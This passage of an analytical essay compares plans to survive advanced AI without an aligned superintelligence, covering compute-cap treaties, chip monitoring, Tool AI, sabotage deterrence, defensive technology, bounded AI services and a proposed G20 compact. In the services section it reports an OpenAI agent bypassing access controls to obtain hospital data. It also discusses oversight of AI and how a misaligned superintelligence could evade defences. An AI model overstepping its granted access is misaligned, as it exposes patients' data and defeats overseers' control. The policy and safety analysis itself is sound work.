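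Faster AI progress leaves less time to make a guardian superintelligence safe, though someone who expects an engineered plague in the 2030s might welcome it because the guardian could be ready sooner. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After ten years, the risk would be 17 per cent. If AI progress doubles in speed but safety research doesn't, superintelligence arrives after five years, when the risk is still 30 per cent.

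If AI sped up safety research just as much, the risk would fall to 17 per cent in five years and nothing would be lost. The work on the 10 known faults suggests this is possible where researchers have a good test for the fault, since the agents can try many methods and keep the best-scoring ones. Nobody has a good test for whether a superintelligence would stay loyal once people could no longer switch it off, so AI will probably speed up that part of the research least.

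## The alternatives critics propose

If AI speeds up its own development more than it speeds up alignment research, plans that don't need an aligned superintelligence become more attractive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
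2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect this and disable it.

The claim that preventing human-caused extinction requires an aligned superintelligence depends on the AI protecting people, which alignment in the sense used here doesn't require. A superintelligence that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space, would count as aligned, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an engineered plague.

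Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all of them fail. They count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction too. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent, or 12.5 per cent without the alignment layer. For someone who trusts alignment most, they suggest chances of working of 10 per cent for a technical plateau, 20 for a ban, 50 for alignment and 40 for oversight. The chance of destruction is then 22 per cent, or 43 per cent without alignment. In both cases alignment halves the chance of destruction, but humanity would probably survive without it. The numbers are only illustrations, and they leave out every danger except AI.

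Cappelen and colleagues see serious problems with all four stories. Oversight, for example, has to work on every dangerous system for thousands of years, and safeguards may lag behind for a while each time AI gains a new ability. A ban would have to last just as long. They think an accident might persuade governments to agree on one, but they know of no accident that has held back a technology for a thousand years.

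Cappelen and colleagues conclude from this that safety work could lead to extinction by preventing a smaller accident that would have prompted a ban. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI that is about to destroy a small city. Because nobody is hurt, there is no ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and kills everyone. Cappelen and colleagues want campaigners to be ready to use accidents that do happen, though they don't conclude that people should let them happen. So far, small accidents have not been enough to bring about a ban. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organizations in 2026, and no government has responded by banning more powerful models.

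### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work on superintelligence everywhere, and researchers at their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and research into better methods. This contradicts the institutions premise, at least for rival AIs, because if states can stop everyone from building a superintelligence, nobody needs one for protection against the others.

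The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could not train another model like it, though they could keep using it.

Governments can verify these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. They would first have to find the existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and then track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing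 models or training new ones. At first the inspectors would need constant physical access, but engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

An allowance of 16 chips makes secret training very slow. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them working at half that speed would take about four years to do 10²⁴ operations. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After four years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 18 days, and after ten years, in about 35 minutes.

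The treaty would therefore also have to stop research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is unavoidable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Secret research is much harder to find than a secret data centre, although researchers usually need a lot of computing power to learn whether an idea works.

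One objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist and that a partial agreement would not last long. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on their book's website (*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*) that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it.

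They are probably right about such leaders, but few leaders are that pessimistic. A leader who put the risk at 10 per cent and suspected a rival of cheating might prefer to build superintelligence first. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against holdouts, and could then disrupt their projects by other means, presumably including force.

Governments could also abuse the new powers that the treaty would give them over computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

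MIRI doesn't intend the ban to be permanent. Governments could lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. This might take decades. Someone who accepts the necessity claim could therefore support the treaty as a way to get an aligned superintelligence rather than a misaligned one. Until then, the treaty would do little about engineered germs except prevent people from using a superintelligence to make them.

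The same is true of a much shorter text that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories, so the coalition is unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

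The institute also polled Americans, and 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result. The poll found that 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development, but some of the others may want a regulated race or have no opinion.

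### Keeping AI as a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy, great generality and superhuman intelligence. He would prevent the development of systems with all three and keep building what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without being autonomous.

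This plan rejects the superintelligence premise. Aguirre thinks that tools used by human scientists could provide almost everything people want from superintelligence, and could also help institutions govern better. He doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, and compares the attempt to a fern trying to control General Motors with "do what the fern wants" written into the company's bylaws. A superintelligence might still treat people well, but only if it chose to. If he is right, people can't act on the necessity claim, because they can't deliberately build an aligned superintelligence.

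Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would also cap how fast a finished system could run. He wants much of the enforcement built into the chips. Each chip would contain a secret cryptographic key, as many phones already do, and would need regular permission to keep working. It could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would stop people from secretly assembling large clusters.

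The same key can show where a chip is. A monitoring station sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the station, because not even light could make a longer round trip in that time.

These caps would weaken as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the same job would take a thousandth of the computing after seven and a half years. He expects the caps to tighten or be replaced by rules about what systems can do. He also wants developers of systems with all three properties to be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

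Liability gives companies a good incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, but nobody can sue after an extinction, so the caps and licences have to prevent one. They also have to withstand strong commercial pressure. A tool that waits for a person at every step is slower than an agent that carries on alone, and companies already sell general-purpose agents. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Narrow tools can also be dangerous. An AI with expert knowledge of virology that only answers questions is neither autonomous nor general, but it could still help someone make a dangerous virus, so Aguirre would regulate it more strictly than other tools.

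### More intelligent people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could align a superintelligence even if a treaty gave them decades. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest using that time to make some people more intelligent than Einstein, probably through biotechnology. They hope these people would notice when they were fooling themselves and expect an idea to work only when it would. Enhanced humans would also have ordinary human emotions, so nobody would have to give them decent motives from scratch.

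Yudkowsky and Soares see enhancing human intelligence as a route to an aligned superintelligence, because the enhanced researchers would eventually build one. Others could reject the premise that superintelligence is needed by arguing that more intelligent people would manage dangerous technology well enough without it.

Either version takes a long time. If parents used genetic technology to have a more intelligent child today, that child would not start doing research for over twenty years. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), one commenter says enhancement will clearly be much slower than developing superintelligence. The author replies that there is a substantial chance of having enough time, and that brain implants might be faster. *New cause area*, an essay in favour of enhancement, also puts a pause in AI development first, but adds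 that in the long run "you still need an out". Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhanced humans could not win a race against the AI companies, so the plan depends on a ban that lasts for decades.

Nielsen objects that more intelligent people would also be better at finding ways to destroy the world. In the best reply, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that doing good takes more ideas than doing harm. For example, performing surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting a patient open. If people already have nearly enough ideas to cause a disaster but lack the ideas to prevent one, extra intelligence should help more with prevention.

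This answers Nielsen fairly well on AI alignment, which needs a few very good ideas that nobody has had yet. It is less convincing on germs. In Sotos's model, doubling the number of people able to release a lethal germ halves humanity's expected survival time. Having more good doctors changes this only if they find a defence. Enhancement would therefore have to come with better defences, or with fewer people who want to do harm.

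tsvibt also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would understand the danger and stop. But some people who already take it seriously have carried on. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and he still runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further worry, which is that a small group of geniuses might seize power. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Designing that institution would be a job for people of ordinary intelligence.

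### Threatening sabotage

States might hold one another back without a treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the world with AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks that quietly spoiled training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

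Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal contradicts the singleton premise, since its purpose is to stop any state from becoming a singleton. It depends on states being able to see what their rivals are doing and damage that work badly enough, and early enough, to matter. To make mistakes less likely, they want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

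Critics, including researchers at RAND, have pointed out that deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in important ways. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to act beforehand, on incomplete intelligence about a research project whose decisive moment may look unremarkable. A successful attack may also achieve little if the victim has copies of its models and rebuilds underground. A government that loses a data centre to a missile might respond with missiles too.

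Hendrycks has replied that deterrence doesn't need a perfectly clear line, because a state that is unsure where the line is has a reason to stay well back. Deterrence of this kind worked tolerably well in the Cold War, though there were several near misses. Mutual sabotage could still reduce one danger by increasing another. If, to use invented figures, sabotage caused one crisis every two years and each crisis had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of such a war within twenty years would be about 18 per cent. Mutual sabotage also does nothing to deter a small group of fanatics, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of terrorists' hands.

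The balance would be most useful as a stopgap. If states fear sabotage enough to want a way out, they have a reason to negotiate the inspections that MIRI's treaty requires.

### Spreading defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in 2023. Like Bostrom's differential technological development, it means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Buterin adds that the protection should not depend on a central authority, which might abuse its power. He cites Switzerland, where mountains helped people defend themselves and keep their self-government.

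This approach contradicts the singleton premise, and also the persistence premise if defences improve faster than weapons. Some of the measures are mundane. For example, filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air, much as treatment plants clean water, and they work even on germs that nobody has identified yet.

Suppose terrorists release a disease as contagious as measles, which each patient would normally pass to 15 other people. It dies out if people prevent more than 14 of those 15 infections, or about 93 per cent. Probably no single measure could do that. But if cleaner air prevented 60 per cent of infections, masks prevented 60 per cent of the rest, and a mediocre vaccine prevented 60 per cent of what was left, only 6.4 per cent would remain. Each patient would then infect 0.96 others on average, and the epidemic would slowly shrink. Real measures would overlap more, few people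 wear masks at home, and the vaccine would arrive late. Still, several imperfect measures together can stop a disease that none of them could stop alone.

Companies that make DNA to order can also compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many of them do this badly. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Governments could require good screening, both from suppliers and in the desktop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA. But even good screening may miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any known one.

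Software is the most promising area because Claude has already proved some security properties of widely used code, and because fixes can spread within a day.

Preventing extinction is also easier than preventing a disaster. Defences that protected only 1 per cent of people would be a terrible failure, but 80 million would survive. Remote islands with sealed borders, or crews and shelters with their own filtered air, could therefore greatly lower the risk of extinction at a small fraction of the cost of protecting everyone. Against mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and water, people would have to stay in the shelters for much longer.

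Scher and colleagues reject defence as a complete answer. They think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against, and that attackers may have an early advantage even where defenders eventually win. They are probably right about a misaligned superintelligence, which could study defences such as air filters and look for ways around them. Their prediction is much less certain for a world without superintelligence, because humans would invent new weapons more slowly and defenders would have longer to respond.

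Buterin partly accepts the point about timing. In January 2025 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive within several years, before the defences were ready, and suggested preparing a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so no country could exempt itself. His plan began as an alternative to central control, but this part of it would give three organizations joint power to restrict AI computing worldwide.

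### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI will become superhuman but doubts that it has to be a single agent with its own goals. In 2019 he described a world of many AI services, each with a limited task and budget and a point at which it stops. One service might design vaccines, another might look for side effects and a third might plan the factory, while people decide what to make. Services like these could also do AI research, so progress could be very fast without any system rewriting itself to pursue its own aims.

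Together, such services might outperform the best humans at nearly every kind of cognitive work. People could then have superintelligent help against plagues and cyberattacks without a superintelligent ruler. Drexler's proposal therefore contradicts the singleton premise and greatly weakens the superintelligence premise. It depends on the services staying within their limits and not acting together against people.

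Some recent evidence counts against that, since a limited task does not always keep an AI within its limits. The OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data had a small, well-defined job, and it still bypassed access controls to finish it. Customers also want AI that can handle a whole project, so they connect services until the combination acts much like an agent.

Drexler argues that highly capable services will probably come before agents and can help people test, watch and contain the agents that follow. Aguirre adds that computing limits would favour this approach, because companies that could not train one enormous model would have more reason to combine smaller ones that people can inspect. But the services model doesn't stop a reckless group from building a dangerous agent, so it needs either enforcement or very good defences. Goertzel's AI Nanny would provide enforcement,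 but it would be a single powerful agent, which Drexler wants to avoid.

### The Manchester Compact

Most of these plans need states to cooperate, and the most prominent current attempt is British. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

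- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acted partly because of a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

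The Compact would not ban superintelligence, but it would be hard to reconcile with the kind of guardian Torres recommended in 2019, since humans would not control a machine they could not overrule. Burnham expects elected governments to manage the danger, contrary to the institutions premise.

So far the Compact is only a proposal. The institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the Manchester summit, which will take place on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Few people know what form the Compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Burnham will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks instead. He needs the approval of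 both the United States and China. But a White House official said in September that the American government would urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

The G20 has agreed easily on principles for AI, adopting a non-binding set in 2019. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. Turobov takes this record as evidence that states can cooperate on AI even when they are competing elsewhere. But companies and governments raced to develop AI throughout those years, so the language evidently did not restrain them. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact with human oversight, according to The Telegraph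 India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

Companies have also been willing to make general commitments. On 4 December 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others went to Buckingham Palace to launch principles they had worked out at King Charles's invitation. Under these principles, developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles aren't meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

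Burnham's supporters can point to a better precedent. Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, used its 2009 summit in London to respond to the financial crisis, and governments set up the Financial Stability Board that month. The board can't force anyone to obey it, but most large economies have adopted many of its standards for banks. The comparison makes the Compact look somewhat more promising than it is, because in 2009 the crisis had already happened and the American government wanted a deal.

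### Do these plans only buy time?

People who favour an aligned superintelligence reply that these defences are all imperfect and can only postpone the disaster, because treaties lapse, chips spread, and vaccines are made for germs that have already appeared. They argue that an aligned superintelligence would be more reliable than any human institution and could make humanity permanently safe.

The reply is partly right. A defence that never improves will eventually fail, however good it is. But a series of temporary defences can give lasting protection if each is better than the one before. For example, if the risk of extinction started at 0.1 per cent a year and better defences halved it every century, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of never destroying itself. People would have to keep improving the defences, and nobody can promise that they will.

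An aligned superintelligence would also have to keep improving, since one with a constant yearly chance of failure would only delay extinction, though perhaps for a very long time.

People who accept the necessity claim also have reason to delay superintelligence. Suppose launching one today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Fifty years of research would cut the launch risk to 18 per cent. If the superforecasters' figures for other dangers are right, waiting that long would add a risk of only about 0.4 per cent from those dangers. The much higher Oxford conference figures would put the added risk at about 8 per cent. So on either estimate, someone certain that humanity needs an aligned superintelligence should still want the treaty or the defences first.

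The objection is strongest against bans. Air filters and secure software can improve every year, but a ban on large training runs gets harder to enforce as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Stopping the research behind those improvements would slow this down. The ban would no longer be needed if researchers used the time to solve alignment, but if alignment turned out to be impossible, the ban would have to last as long as people knew how to build computers. Critch's pivotal processes could make a ban sturdier by having many countries build the means of enforcement, but they would not remove the need for it.

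The objection also holds for a weapon that one person could make and nobody could defend against. Gradual improvement doesn't help if the first use kills everyone, so people would need the kind of policing that Bostrom and Nielsen discuss. A superintelligence might police better, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

The plans cover different dangers, so several of them could work together. A treaty would deal with rival AIs while defences dealt with germs, for instance. The table compares them with an aligned superintelligence:

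| Plan | Rival AIs | Engineered germs and other inventions | How long it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty against superintelligence | Covered while it holds | Hardly covered | Until people can align a superintelligence, or forever if they can't |
| Tool AI with computing limits | Covered while the limits hold | Partly covered, through better medicine and detection | Until people can safely open the gates, or forever if they can't |
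| Enhanced humans | Covered only if they solve alignment during a ban | Could help or harm | For a while, if they build an aligned superintelligence; otherwise forever |
| Mutual sabotage | Covers state projects that rivals can detect | Not covered, and could cause a war | Until states agree on something better |
| Defensive acceleration | Covers hacking, but probably not a hostile superintelligence | Covered where a defence is possible | Forever, though people can replace each defence with a better one |
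| Bounded AI services | Reduces the demand for agents but doesn't stop them | Partly covered, through faster research | Forever, unless something else stops dangerous agents |
| Manchester Compact | Partly covered, if states enforce it | Covers only misuse of AI | As long as companies build more powerful AI |
| Aligned superintelligence | Covered if it can stop its rivals | Covered if it can find every plot or build every defence | Forever, from the day of its launch |
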